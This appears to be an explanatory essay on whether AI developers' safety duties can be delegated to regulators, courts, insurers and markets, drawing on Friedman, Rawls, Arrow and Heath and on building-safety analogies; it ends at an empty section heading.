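# Whether AI developers' safety responsibilities can be delegated to external regulation

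## What it would mean to leave AI safety to regulators

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, courts, insurers, customers and investors can all press them to keep their products safe. People have long asked whether a business may therefore leave safety to these groups and pursue profit within the limits they set. The question came up in a public dispute about AI in September 2026.

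At Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's yearly conference in San Francisco, OpenAI head Sam Altman said on 15 September that he was "very confident" in his industry's ability to develop AI safely, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) reported. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no need for new laws or regulations. He argued that market forces are already at work and that a company that lacks confidence in a product's safety should simply not release it, according to Times of Oman's *Jensen Huang, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei bat for AI safety and transparency* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on governments to regulate the sector, and critics as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon objected to leaving such decisions to the industry's leaders, as Martin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says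 world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*. Marc Benioff, the Salesforce chief executive who interviewed the speakers, took a middle position. He said afterwards that the companies can set their own pace and must be held accountable, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

Altman and Huang wanted companies to keep responsibility for safety rather than hand it to the state. Amodei, who does want regulation, also urged companies to start by examining their own record. So they disagreed mostly about whether outside rules should exist. A different question arises once they do. Suppose a country has AI laws, a regulator that enforces them and courts that award damages. May a frontier developer there obey the law, pursue its commercial goals and consider its safety duties done? Or does it keep duties that no regulator, court or market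 can take over?

There are two possible reasons why an AI developer would keep its safety responsibilities under external regulation. In principle, perhaps nobody who makes a dangerous thing can pass on the duty to make it safe, however good the inspectors are. In practice, existing regulators may not be good enough to take on that duty, even if a better regulator could.

### Which responsibilities can change hands

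To delegate a task is to hand it to another party so that one no longer has to do it. Whether a responsibility can be delegated in the same way depends on which sense of the word is meant. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in separating four senses: a person may have caused an event, hold a role with tasks and duties attached to it, be liable to a legal penalty, or be morally responsible. Here it helps to split the role into the task itself and the oversight of the task, and to set aside the causal sense, since no agreement can change what caused an event.

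A builder adding a storey to a house in England has *task responsibility*, the duty to carry out a particular piece of work. The builder can easily pass much of this responsibility to others, such as an electrician who does the wiring and an engineer who works out the load on the beams. The local building control inspector takes on less than one might expect. In *Client, designer and contractor dutyholder responsibilities*, a guide to the current rules, Runnymede Borough Council explains that building control only inspects and enforces, and gives no design advice. The inspector provides a second check, which isn't delegation unless the builder stops checking because the inspector is coming.

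*Supervisory responsibility* is the duty to make sure that a task is done, and to act if it is not. *Moral Responsibilities and Duties*, an essay that draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin, gives the example of a ship's captain, who can leave the steering to a first officer but must still make sure the ship avoids the icebergs. Trying hard is not enough, because a captain has to get the ship and the people aboard safely to port, just as parents have to get their children fed (Adams 2014, *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*). For the builder, supervision means having grounds to think that the wiring will be sound, checking on it now and then, and stepping in if the electrician is doing it badly. English law makes this duty explicit. Regulation 11J, as quoted by Calderdale Council, requires anyone who carries out building work to ensure that their own work, and the work of people under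 their control, is properly planned, managed and monitored.

The builder can hire a site manager to supervise, but keeps the responsibility of making sure that the manager does so. ICAC, Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, likewise advises people who have delegated supervision not to cut back their own site visits and spot checks. The inspector differs from the site manager because the builder did not appoint the inspector and cannot give the inspector orders. The hard part of the question about AI is whether a firm can pass supervisory responsibility to a public authority that it does not control. The rules settle this for building work in England, where Runnymede Borough Council tells clients, the people who commission the work, that they can delegate tasks but not their overall legal responsibility.

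*Legal liability* means exposure to a court's penalty or to an order to pay compensation. Legislators decide who bears it and can change that decision. Private parties can also shift its cost: an electrician may agree to reimburse a builder for any claim over the wiring, and an insurer may pay in place of both. The person held liable is not always the person most at fault. Porter and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been negligent, alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company.

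*Blame* is the hardest of the four to transfer. Porter and colleagues propose that people deserve blame if they caused the harm by a free choice, could reasonably have foreseen it, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others may expect. A contract cannot change those facts after the event, but delegating work beforehand can, because it changes who is in a position to know about a problem. A builder who relied on an engineer's plausible calculation is less to blame for a weak beam than one who saw it bend and hoped that the inspector would not notice.

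One party's blame does not shrink because another party is also at fault. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* found that the need for building control approval should have ensured that someone caught errors in the design and materials before work began, but did not. Despite the inspectors' failure, the inquiry held that the main contractor, Rydon, "bears considerable responsibility", as quoted in Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry*. In a statement printed by FMJ, the inquiry's chairman said that all the organisations had contributed, though they were not all equally responsible.

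### The outside constraints on a firm

If a developer did leave safety to others, it would be relying on some mixture of five things.

Rules set before harm require a firm to take precautions whether or not anyone has been hurt. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires producers of high-risk systems to assess before deployment whether those systems comply with the law. Such rules work only as well as the rule-maker understands the hazard. Liability applies after harm, so nobody has to list the precautions in advance. The firm chooses its own, knowing that it may have to pay. Martin quotes a post that Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote after Altman's remarks, arguing that labs "face significant liability" for harm and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. But a negligence claim, the most common kind in English-speaking legal systems, puts a heavy burden on the victim, who must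 show that the firm owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered.

Insurance spreads the cost of liability. It can also work as private regulation, since an insurer that expects to pay has reason to inspect firms, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. To set a premium, the insurer needs some idea of how often losses happen. In an audit, an outside examiner compares a firm's conduct with a standard and reports the result, but the report has an effect only if a regulator, an insurer or a customer acts on it. Firms also face pressure from customers and investors, which is what Huang had in mind. Customers avoid products they think are unsafe, and investors dislike scandals and lawsuits.

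Economists have a standard account of when that last kind of pressure fails. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, a company sells access to a chatbot, and a satisfied customer uses the chatbot to write a scam that takes a stranger's savings. Neither the company nor the customer bears the loss. Externalities are one source of *market failure*, in which competition produces an inefficient result, meaning that another arrangement could have left everybody better off.

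Suppose a precaution costs a developer £1 million and prevents £3 million of expected harm. Of that harm, £500,000 would fall on the developer through lost business and £2.5 million on strangers. A developer that counts only its own losses will skip the precaution, since it would spend £1 million to save £500,000. If courts made it pay for all the harm to strangers, the precaution would save it £3 million, and it would take it. If courts made it pay only one time in ten, the expected saving would fall to £750,000, and it would skip the precaution. A rule requiring the precaution would give the right result without a lawsuit, provided the rule-maker knew of the precaution and could tell whether the developer had taken it.

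*Information asymmetry* means that one party to a transaction knows more than the other. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will not pay extra for the safe one, so a developer that spends money on safety gets little back. Regulators have the same trouble telling safe models from dangerous ones. Developers do not know everything either. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes on top of another firm's general-purpose model. The model's developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find the weaknesses it inherits from the model.

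### What sets AI apart

All of this would also apply to an ordinary manufacturer, such as a ladder maker. Three features make frontier AI safety harder to leave to regulators, and they concern the worst harms more than the everyday ones. Courts and regulators can learn from everyday harms, such as fraud and faulty medical summaries, in the usual way because these are frequent and limited in scale.

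The worst harms could be very large and impossible to undo. The September dispute followed the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade if left unchecked. Altman, despite his confidence, said that the world was right to be afraid. The likelihood of such a disaster is disputed, but its size matters for delegation even if the likelihood is low, because compensation requires survivors and a firm with enough money to pay them.

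Harms of that kind are also rare or without precedent. According to *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望* (Zhao, 2026), a report in Chinese, Altman compared AI with flying. He said some accidents are unavoidable, and that air travel became so safe through experience, federal oversight and a culture of reporting incidents. The comparison works well for small failures, but it includes federal oversight, which is slightly at odds with the idea that the industry can manage alone. It also depends on learning from accidents, which was possible because the industry and its regulator survived each one and could investigate it. Insurers, courts and legislators that wait for the first example of an irreversible harm will act too late to prevent it.

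The developer also sees most of the safety evidence first. In Huang's recipe for safety, the company builds test environments, tests the product in them, and holds it back until confident. All of this happens inside the company, before outsiders have a product to examine, so a regulator learns only what the developer reports or the law entitles the regulator to see. A building inspector can compare a building with its drawings, but modern AI may have no equivalent because, as Porter and colleagues point out, machine-learning systems reach their goals without an explicit set of instructions. The developer's knowledge is also incomplete, but the developer still knows more than anyone else.

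### Three possible answers

Under *full delegation*, a developer that obeys the law has met its safety duties. Public bodies are responsible for supervision. Legislators and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable, and courts deal with harms the rules fail to prevent. If a lawful model causes a disaster, the people who wrote or enforced the rules are at fault. The developer still has plenty of safety work to do to comply with the law, but public bodies decide what that work is.

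Under *no delegation*, the developer is as responsible for the safety of its models as it would be if no regulator existed. Outside bodies can add checks and penalties, but complying with their rules does not excuse the developer from blame. People who hold this view may want strict laws or none at all. Huang's remarks fit the view in one respect, because he leaves release decisions to the company, though he counts on the market to make companies decide well.

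Under *partial delegation*, a developer hands some safety tasks to others but keeps some duties itself. A public body might set the limit of acceptable risk, an outside laboratory might run tests, and an insurer might compensate victims, while the developer must still watch whether these arrangements work and act when they do not. This remaining duty can range from only reporting what the developer finds to withholding a legal product that it has reason to think dangerous.

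The answers differ most clearly when a model has passed every legal test but the developer's own staff have found something worrying in an area no rule covers. If responsibility is fully delegated, the company may release the model. If none is delegated, the company must resolve the worry itself, and is to blame if it releases the model anyway and harm follows. Under the thin version of partial delegation, it must tell the regulator what its staff have found, and much then depends on whether the regulator can act before the release date.

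## Philosophical arguments for dividing the work between firms and the state

People can favour full delegation because they think safety matters too much to leave to company managers, whom the public did not choose and cannot remove. The best-known argument of this kind is more than fifty years old and concerns business in general.

### Friedman's case against social responsibility

In *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman attacked the idea that companies should pursue social aims at the expense of profit. Only people have responsibilities, he wrote, so a duty of "business" must in practice be a duty of the executives who run it. He argued that executives, as the owners' employees and agents, owe it to them to run the company as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible.

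Friedman argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires, and more than is good for the company, is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if returns fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages fall, and any of them could have spent it on the environment themselves. The executive has in effect taxed them and decided how to spend the proceeds. Friedman thought that only governments should do that, because they have elections, legislatures and courts to keep taxes roughly in line with what the public wants. He wrote that such an executive is "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist", although the shareholders appointed the executive for a different purpose.

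He also doubted that executives would handle social problems well. They are presumably experts in making, selling or financing a product, but that does not make them experts on inflation, one of his examples. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may only leave customers with more money to spend elsewhere, or cause shortages by producing less. Even an executive who could predict the effects would not know how much cost to impose on owners, customers and staff, or what the company's fair share was. The policy also might not last, since shareholders can dismiss the executive, and customers and employees can leave for less scrupulous rivals.

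Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for slow political processes. He rejected it on principle, arguing that people who make it have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and now want to achieve the same goals by undemocratic means.

Friedman's argument about pollution control also applies to AI safety testing that no law requires. A manager who delays a model by six months for extra tests, when the law already allows its release, costs the owners revenue and keeps a product from customers. In Friedman's view, the manager must either show that the delay benefits the company, perhaps by avoiding lawsuits, or leave the matter to legislators.

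Some of Friedman's steps apply to AI developers better than others. The step about agency depends on what the owners want, and Friedman accepted that some owners want something other than profit, as when people set up a hospital or a school. If the owners of an AI developer founded it to make AI safe, its managers would serve them by spending money on safety. The step about competence applies only in part. A developer's staff probably know more than any legislator about what their model can do, and testing it is part of their job, whereas fighting inflation is not part of a carmaker's. But they have no special knowledge of how much danger strangers should accept for the sake of a useful product. In his reply about urgency, Friedman assumes that the majority has heard the case and rejected it. That is fair if a legislature debated a safety bill and voted it down, but not if the developer discovered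 the danger last week and no legislator has heard of it.

### What Friedman's limits still require

Friedman set limits on how companies may pursue profit. Executives must respect the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and must compete "without deception or fraud". Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, complain that his critics often leave these limits out. When they searched academic websites with Google, they got 4,980 results for the essay's headline and only 416 for the clause about staying within the rules of the game. They also point out that Friedman was suspicious of businessmen, and that his real target was managers who use company money to make themselves look important.

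Friedman's ban on deception would stop an AI developer from advertising a model as safe while keeping quiet about tests that suggested otherwise, even in a country with no AI laws. Ethical custom might require more, but Friedman did not define it, and a new industry may not have much of it. Custom is also a weak limit because the firms themselves set it by what they do. A company that releases a model without checking whether it can help people build weapons arguably breaks with custom if nearly every other developer does that check, but not if hardly any do.

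Friedman also accepted that executives may follow their conscience by refusing to work for a particular company or by leaving their job, because they then give up their own time and income rather than the owners' money. He would have had no objection in principle to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, but he would have objected if Coxon had stayed and spent the owners' money on precautions the owners did not want.

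### The division of moral labour

Friedman argued from the rights of owners and voters. Egalitarian philosophers disagreed with him about much else but reached a similar arrangement. They asked how people can treat everyone fairly and still have lives of their own, and proposed a *division of moral labour*, in which institutions secure fairness or safety so that individuals and firms may pursue their own aims within the rules.

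The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978) that a theory of justice should start with the "basic structure" of society. This is how the major institutions fit together into one system, assign rights and duties, and shape how people share the benefits of cooperation. It includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the family. Rawls dealt with the basic structure first and left other cases, which would include a company's conduct, for later, rather than seeking principles that apply equally to everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, fair institutions of this kind leave individuals free to use their liberties as they see fit within the rules.

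Thomas Porter's 2011 review of *Equality and Tradition*, a book by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, explains why Scheffler gives the job of ensuring fairness to institutions rather than relying on people to behave well. In a complex modern society, no workable set of rules for personal conduct can guarantee that the system as a whole is fair. A shopkeeper may deal honestly with every customer and supplier, but doesn't know whether millions of honest deals add up to a fair distribution of income, and couldn't correct an unfair one. A tax system can correct it. The same applies to some kinds of safety. Suppose ten developers each release a model that slightly raises the risk of a large cyberattack, and each increase is small enough to accept by itself. None of the developers knows or controls the total increase, but a regulator could.

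Thomas Nagel, another philosopher in this tradition, imagined a world where institutions meet most of the claims that people have on one another simply as people. Individuals could then give "considerable attention and energy to their own lives" (quoted in *Morality—and the State*, 2022). A mother could spend the evening with her children instead of helping strangers in greater need, because her taxes already pay for the strangers' hospital. Scheffler similarly saw the division as a strategy for making room for different values. If institutions are responsible for justice, people can act as friendship and family require without giving up on equality.

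Nagel and Scheffler were writing about individuals, and extending their argument to companies is a further step. In the symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler writes that the division of moral labour is "not an apology for economic self-interest". A mother's relationships would suffer if she had to weigh everybody's interests equally, and her claim to favour them does not depend on its being good for society. A company has no family or friends, so letting it pursue profit has to be justified by the good this does for other people, for example through cheaper and better products. That justification is often sound, but it fails whenever the pursuit of profit does more harm than good.

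Nagel also worried, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, that official roles such as soldier or police interrogator can give people "a feeling of moral insulation", because they can tell themselves that they are only doing their job. An engineer who says that safety is the regulator's business may have the same feeling. The engineer may still be right, but the comfort this belief gives is a reason to check it.

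To simplify his theory, Rawls described a well-ordered society in which everyone complies with just institutions and does their part, so he did not have to ask what a firm should do when its rivals cheat. He also began with a single, closed society and postponed the question of relations between countries. But AI models cross borders easily. A model that an American company released under American rules may put Kenyans at risk, and Kenyans had no vote on those rules.

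### Who may decide how much risk the public bears

Friedman complained of taxation without representation, but in AI the more serious complaint would be that people bear risks without representation. Suppose a developer estimates that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, or one expected death a year. The model would also help hospitals save 50 lives a year. Some people would readily accept this, but others would refuse because they think one disaster on that scale is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over thousands of years, or because the people at risk are not the patients who benefit. More research may improve the estimate, but it will not settle this disagreement. Legislators, unlike a private company, have a mandate to settle it on behalf of the people who bear the risk, who can vote them out if they dislike the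 result.

Many people would say that developers already make this decision through a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company that relies on its own framework writes the rule, applies it to its own model, and judges whether it has complied, which are the three roles Friedman did not want executives to combine. The staff who do this answer to the company, even if they are careful and well-meaning.

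This democratic argument is a strong reason for public rules but a weaker reason for a company to do no more than the rules require. A developer decides how much risk strangers will bear whether it releases a dangerous model or holds it back. If legislators have considered the danger and set a limit, the developer can cite their decision. If they have never considered it, nobody with a public mandate has accepted the risk, so releasing the model has no more democratic authority than delaying it.

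Even when the law sets a limit, a company that takes less risk than it allows mostly gives up its own sales, since customers can usually buy from a rival, whereas exceeding the limit overrides the public's decision. Defenders of delegation reply that legislators presumably chose the limit because they wanted the product's benefits as well as protection from it. If a company with few rivals withholds a lawful medical model, patients go without something their representatives decided they should be able to have. This reply is stronger when the company has more market power. Friedman did not mind individual proprietors spending their own money on good causes, partly because they seldom have monopoly power and so any cost to their customers tends to be small. He might have been less relaxed about frontier AI developers, since only a few companies can train such models. But if a model is dangerous,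 its release may also affect far more people than a small proprietor could.

### Where profit-seeking needs correcting

Public rules are most useful where maximising profit is inefficient for society. The economist Kenneth Arrow named two such situations in his 1973 essay "Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency", in a passage quoted in *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies* (Cato and Lutz, 2018). The first is an externality such as pollution, and the second is an information asymmetry in the seller's favour, "particularly with regard to safety". Frontier AI can involve both situations at once.

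Arrow thought that firms in these situations should be under some obligation, "whether ethical, moral, or legal", and that the obligation has to be part of some definite social institution. Defenders of delegation can agree, since this means that appeals to managers' consciences will not achieve much by themselves. But the institution does not have to be the state. One of Arrow's examples was the ethical code of doctors. Patients cannot test an operation before they have it, and often cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, so doctors want a code that reassures patients. They also want their colleagues to keep to it, because patients who cannot tell doctors apart will hold one doctor's misconduct against the others. AI developers may have a similar interest in a common code, though each would be tempted to break it if nobody would notice.

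Arrow returned to the choice of tools forty years later, in a 2013 paper on environmental problems with Kinzig and others. Cato and Lutz report that it covers four approaches: regulation, financial interventions, campaigns to change social norms, and arrangements that make good behaviour convenient and visible. Economists have traditionally used the first two, which for AI might be a required safety test and a tax on risky releases. A campaign might try to make engineers ashamed to release an untested model, and a public register of test results would make good behaviour visible.

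These tools can interfere with each other. Cato and Lutz describe a study by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which childcare centres in Israel introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and their number did not return to its old level after the fine ended. One interpretation is that parents had felt a duty to be on time and came to think of lateness as something they could pay for. AI developers are very different from late parents, and a large fine might have had a different effect. Still, a legislator who wants to replace a firm's sense of duty with a penalty should make sure that the penalty is high enough to be effective on its own.

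Arrow's position was therefore between full delegation and no delegation. He thought that markets work well under many conditions. In *The Organization of Economic Activity*, he also suggested that social norms, including norms of trust, may be "reactions of society to compensate for market failures". On this view, moral duties help correct failures that law and prices do not fully correct. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the philosopher Joseph Heath starts from the same kinds of failure and concludes that firms have duties beyond those imposed by regulation.

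### Five conditions of delegation

Friedman, Rawls and Arrow all relied on institutions that do their job. For AI safety, that comes down to five conditions:

1. *Coverage* means that the rules deal with the hazard in question, which matters because legislators who have never considered a danger have not decided how much of it the public should bear.
2. *Information* means that the rule-maker understands the hazard, since Friedman's objection to executives who make policy without the necessary knowledge applies to officials too.
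3. *Enforcement* means that somebody detects violations and makes firms stop or pay, because a firm that can safely ignore a rule will go on passing costs to strangers, as in Arrow's example of pollution.
4. *Timely correction* means that public bodies can fix a bad rule or stop a dangerous product before the harm is done, because Friedman's advice to persuade the majority first is no use if the majority can act only afterwards.
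5. *Independence* means that the firms do not control the people who make and apply the rules, because a company that writes its own rules through a friendly regulator is once again the legislator in its own case.

Defenders of delegation should accept these conditions because they come from their own arguments. Friedman let executives concentrate on profit because he expected a democratic process to set the limits. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson, who discuss his scheme, find that corporate social responsibility can raise or lower social welfare, depending on the costs of political capture. In Scheffler's account, citizens can get on with their lives because the basic structure is already working properly. A defender who dropped the conditions would have to say that a company may expose people to any danger that nobody stops it from creating, which neither Friedman nor Rawls believed.

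The conditions need not be met perfectly. Speed limits make roads safer although the police catch only some of the drivers who break them. Coverage does not require a list of every precaution either. *Modern Man and His Corporations*, a Chicago Booth essay from about 1971, notes that the law can require parents to care for a child but cannot spell out everything that this involves. A general legal duty to take reasonable care might cover hazards that no legislator has thought of, if courts can apply it in time. How well each condition must hold depends on how bad a failure would be. Weak enforcement matters more for a rule against helping people make biological weapons, where a failure could kill a great many people, than for a rule about misleading chatbot advertisements, where some customers lose money.

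If one of the conditions fails, a defender of delegation can say that the country should fix its regulator rather than ask companies to do the regulator's work. That may well be the best long-term solution, but it could take years. Meanwhile, the developer has no public decision to rely on and still has to decide whether to release its next model.

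## Philosophical arguments that firms keep duties of their own

A developer with no public decision to rely on still needs some standard for deciding whether to release a model. Joseph Heath offers one that accepts most of the case for profit-seeking but forbids companies to profit from market failures, even where the law allows it. Other philosophers derive similar duties from ideas about harm and responsibility rather than economics. Heath and the others all have to answer the objection that a rival will release the same model anyway.

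### Heath's market failures approach

Friedman began with what executives owe the owners, whereas Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, begins with a puzzle about competition. Much of everyday morality exists to stop people from pursuing their own interests in ways that leave everyone worse off, yet competitions encourage this. If one runner trains for three hours a day, the others must do the same to keep up, and the most talented runner probably still wins. The runners might all prefer to train less, but society holds the race anyway because spectators enjoy it.

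Markets work in a similar way. When two shops have unsold stock, each can gain by undercutting the other, so both cut their prices and end up with lower profits. Their customers benefit, and everybody else gets prices that reflect how scarce things are. Such competition tends towards *Pareto efficiency*, a state in which no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. For Heath, this benefit to society justifies the pursuit of profit. In his view, managers must seek profit in ways consistent with the reason for having markets, though they need not aim at the public good.

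That rules out making money from market failures. In 1994, some Hungarian paprika makers were improving the colour of their spice with ground-up old paint, which often contained lead. Other makers had to do the same to keep up, and many people got lead poisoning before officials ordered all the paprika off the shelves. The makers competed fiercely by exploiting what buyers could not see. In a note to *Business Ethics without Stakeholders* (2006), Heath quotes Arrow, who wrote that the usual efficiency arguments for maximising profit do not apply in such cases and that "it is wrong to obfuscate the issue by invoking them".

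In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Heath listed ten rules for managers, which Blunden (2021), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, reproduces. Heath was not writing about AI, but four of them apply to it easily:

- *Minimise negative externalities.* A developer should not save money on safety tests if strangers would bear the resulting losses.
- *Reduce information asymmetries between the firm and its customers.* It should tell a hospital what it knows about a model's errors, even if the hospital has not asked.
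- *Compete only through price and quality.* It may win customers with a cheaper model, but not with one that is cheap because other people carry the risk.
- *Do not oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections.* It should not lobby against a useful testing rule because the rule would cost it money.

Under the other six, managers should not exploit scattered ownership, erect barriers to entry, use profits from one product to drive out competitors in another, seek tariffs or similar protection, try to influence price levels, or behave opportunistically towards customers and other firms.

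Heath's rule about lobbying matters most for delegation. He points to the oil companies that fought the ban on leaded petrol and the American carmakers that lobbied against mandatory seat belts. He calls this "doubly unethical", because the firms exploited a market failure and then spent money to keep it in place. A developer that has weakened a safety rule can hardly defend itself by citing the rule as the public's decision, since that defence relies on the public's independence, which the developer has damaged. Heath's wording is perhaps too broad, because a clumsy rule may have a good aim and still do harm. A developer that thinks a rule is clumsy could reasonably argue for a better one, as long as it does not use the clumsiness as a reason to have no rule.

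Friedman's supporters might say that the law already prohibits the worst tactics, so obeying it is enough. Heath replies that the law is "a blunt instrument". Officials cannot enforce some rules, and others carry penalties so small that breaking them is profitable. Some rules would cost too much to administer, and legislators have not yet addressed some problems. One of his examples is a company that advertises food as "now fat free" although it never contained any fat. The claim is true but misleading, and it would be hard to write a law against every such claim.

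Heath also thinks managers are usually best placed to tell whether a saving comes from a real reduction in costs or from shifting costs to somebody else. A developer that halves its testing budget knows whether it has found a faster way to run the same tests or has dropped half of them, while a regulator may see only the smaller budget.

These are failures of coverage, enforcement and information. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Professionalism, Agency, and Market Failures*, adds a failure of timely correction, since regulators are often slow to react to new developments. He sums up the approach as a legal and moral duty for managers to obey existing laws, and a moral duty to comply with the laws that should exist. The second is a *beyond-compliance duty*, a firm's moral duty to do more than the law requires. He warns against taking the formula too literally, since there may be good reasons not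 to have a particular law, such as its cost.

Heath supports partial delegation. As Blunden explains, he leaves equality mainly to the state, because taxes can redistribute income while distorting prices less than companies would by trying to set fair ones. A developer could therefore charge what the market will bear and leave poverty to the tax system, but it could not leave the safety of strangers to the state in the same way.

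### Efficiency in an imperfect world

Perfect competition requires an economy with no externalities or information asymmetries, and no such economy exists. The theorem of the second best shows that once one condition fails, satisfying more of the others may not increase efficiency. Heath therefore argues that Friedman cannot assume society gains whenever firms compete a little harder.

In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) uses the theorem to argue against Heath. He argues that the conditions of perfect competition do not all hold, and that satisfying as many of the remaining ones as possible does not give the most efficient result. He concludes that Heath's approach cannot provide substantive ethical guidance.

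Suppose, for example, that a company has a monopoly on a certain kind of model and sells 100 subscriptions, each of which causes £3 of harm to strangers. Competition would lower the price and raise sales to 200. If each extra subscription gives buyers and sellers a combined gain of £2, they gain £200 in total and strangers lose another £300. Ending the monopoly therefore leaves society £100 worse off, because the high price was limiting the harm.

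Blunden accepts that removing a market failure does not guarantee greater efficiency. He defends Heath's rules as generalisations that usually hold where markets are reasonably competitive, and doubts that any rule in applied ethics could do better. He adds that governments already keep competition out of the industries where the theorem matters most, such as sewers and power grids.

Frontier AI has few sellers, so it may not count as reasonably competitive, and Steinberg's objection is a serious one against using Heath's rules to decide what a developer should charge. The objection is much weaker against a duty to prevent large harms. In theory, even a safety precaution could backfire, but if a £1 million precaution prevents a disaster that would kill thousands, a distorted price elsewhere in the economy is very unlikely to cancel the benefit.

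Steinberg doubts that managers can follow Heath's rules. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) doubt that following them would be enough, even in a perfect market. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows blue ones. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves. No market failure has occurred, so Heath's rules do not forbid anything that happened. Heath can say that the state should redistribute money to Ann, but Endörfer and Larue reply that he must then show that the market's gains are large enough to leave people better off after tax.

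The closest parallel to Ann's case in AI is a translator whose clients switch to a chatbot. A death caused by a model helping a poisoner is different, because it is an ordinary externality, which Heath's rules cover. Ann's case therefore shows that his approach is incomplete as an ethics of AI, but it is a weak objection to what he would require on safety.

Their next objection, which affects safety more directly, is that Heath asks either too much of firms or too little. A factory that pollutes a river may also sell cheap goods to the people downstream, so the efficient amount of pollution may be more than zero. To find that amount, the factory would have to know how all those people weigh cheap goods against clean water. Heath could instead ask only that each trade benefit both parties, but that would allow a monopolist's overpriced sale, which still benefits the buyer, and trades that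 do terrible damage to someone else. An AI developer is worse placed than the factory, since it could not learn from any market price how much risk of an engineered epidemic the public would accept in return for faster drug discovery.

Endörfer and Larue also doubt that ethics can fill the gaps that regulation leaves. They argue that firms that knowingly exploit a market failure will ignore moral advice, and firms that cannot see the failure will not benefit from it. Only firms that mean well but have never heard of Heath's rules would change what they do. This division seems too simple, because people within a company disagree, and an engineer who thinks a release would be wrong may persuade an undecided manager. Even if some firms would ignore a duty, they may still have it.

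Endörfer and Larue would forbid some conduct that the law allows. They would permit trades that benefit both parties, but not discrimination or the exploitation of market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. Their test is whether each person affected could accept the arrangement, and it applies to firms that knew or should have known about the harm. This view suits AI safety better than Heath's original version, because a developer can see that the people at risk have neither agreed to the danger nor received anything in return without calculating the efficient level of harm.

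Heath later simplified his rules in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). The new version has four obligations, according to a review by Mejia and Mass (2024), *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*. Firms should show restraint when they have market power, avoid or at least minimise negative externalities, refrain from creating or exploiting information asymmetries, and avoid behaviour that makes contracts more costly. He also lists three things firms may always do in their own interest: decide how much to make or buy, decide what price to charge or pay, and shift the supply curve, for example by producing more efficiently. The obligation to minimise externalities partly answers the complaint about impossible knowledge, because a developer can often reduce a danger without knowing its ideal level.

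Mejia and Mass prefer the new list but still find it hard to apply, because few managers have the training in economics and philosophy to recognise a morally objectionable market failure. They also find it one-sided. In Heath's account, a salesperson's lie is wrong only if it damages trust so badly that people avoid trading, but Mejia and Mass think the customer has a complaint either way.

Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, recommends that managers seek democratic guidance when they have discretion in how they interpret their ethical requirements. An AI developer could follow this advice by asking a legislative committee how much risk is acceptable before setting a limit in its safety framework. The developer would still have a duty to act on the answer, but would not have to decide alone how much danger strangers should accept.

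### Whether the duties bind managers or owners

Heath's earlier work presented these rules as a professional code for managers, like those of doctors and lawyers. Von Kriegstein, who broadly supports the approach, thinks the duty to protect the market's efficiency cannot come from the manager's role alone, because managers are there to help their company succeed, not to look after the market as a whole. He compares them with footballers, who give spectators a better game by trying to win than by trying to entertain.

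He assigns the duty instead to shareholders, who seek profit through the market and so must seek it in ways that fit the justification for having markets. Managers inherit the duty through what the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster called the *nemo dat* principle, that people may not hire someone to do what they may not do themselves. Friedman's premise that executives are the owners' agents therefore counts against his own conclusion. If the owners may not endanger strangers to save money, they cannot authorise a manager to do so, and a manager who does it anyway cannot defend it as loyalty to them.

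Mejia and Mass say that Heath's newer book also extends beyond managers to every economic actor in a capitalist system. If so, an investor who presses an AI developer to release a model early would share the duty with the chief executive who agrees. The *nemo dat* principle also covers contractors, so a developer cannot hire a less scrupulous testing company to overlook a danger. The principle does not settle whether a developer may leave safety to a regulator, because the developer did not hire the regulator.

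### Duties that do not rest on efficiency

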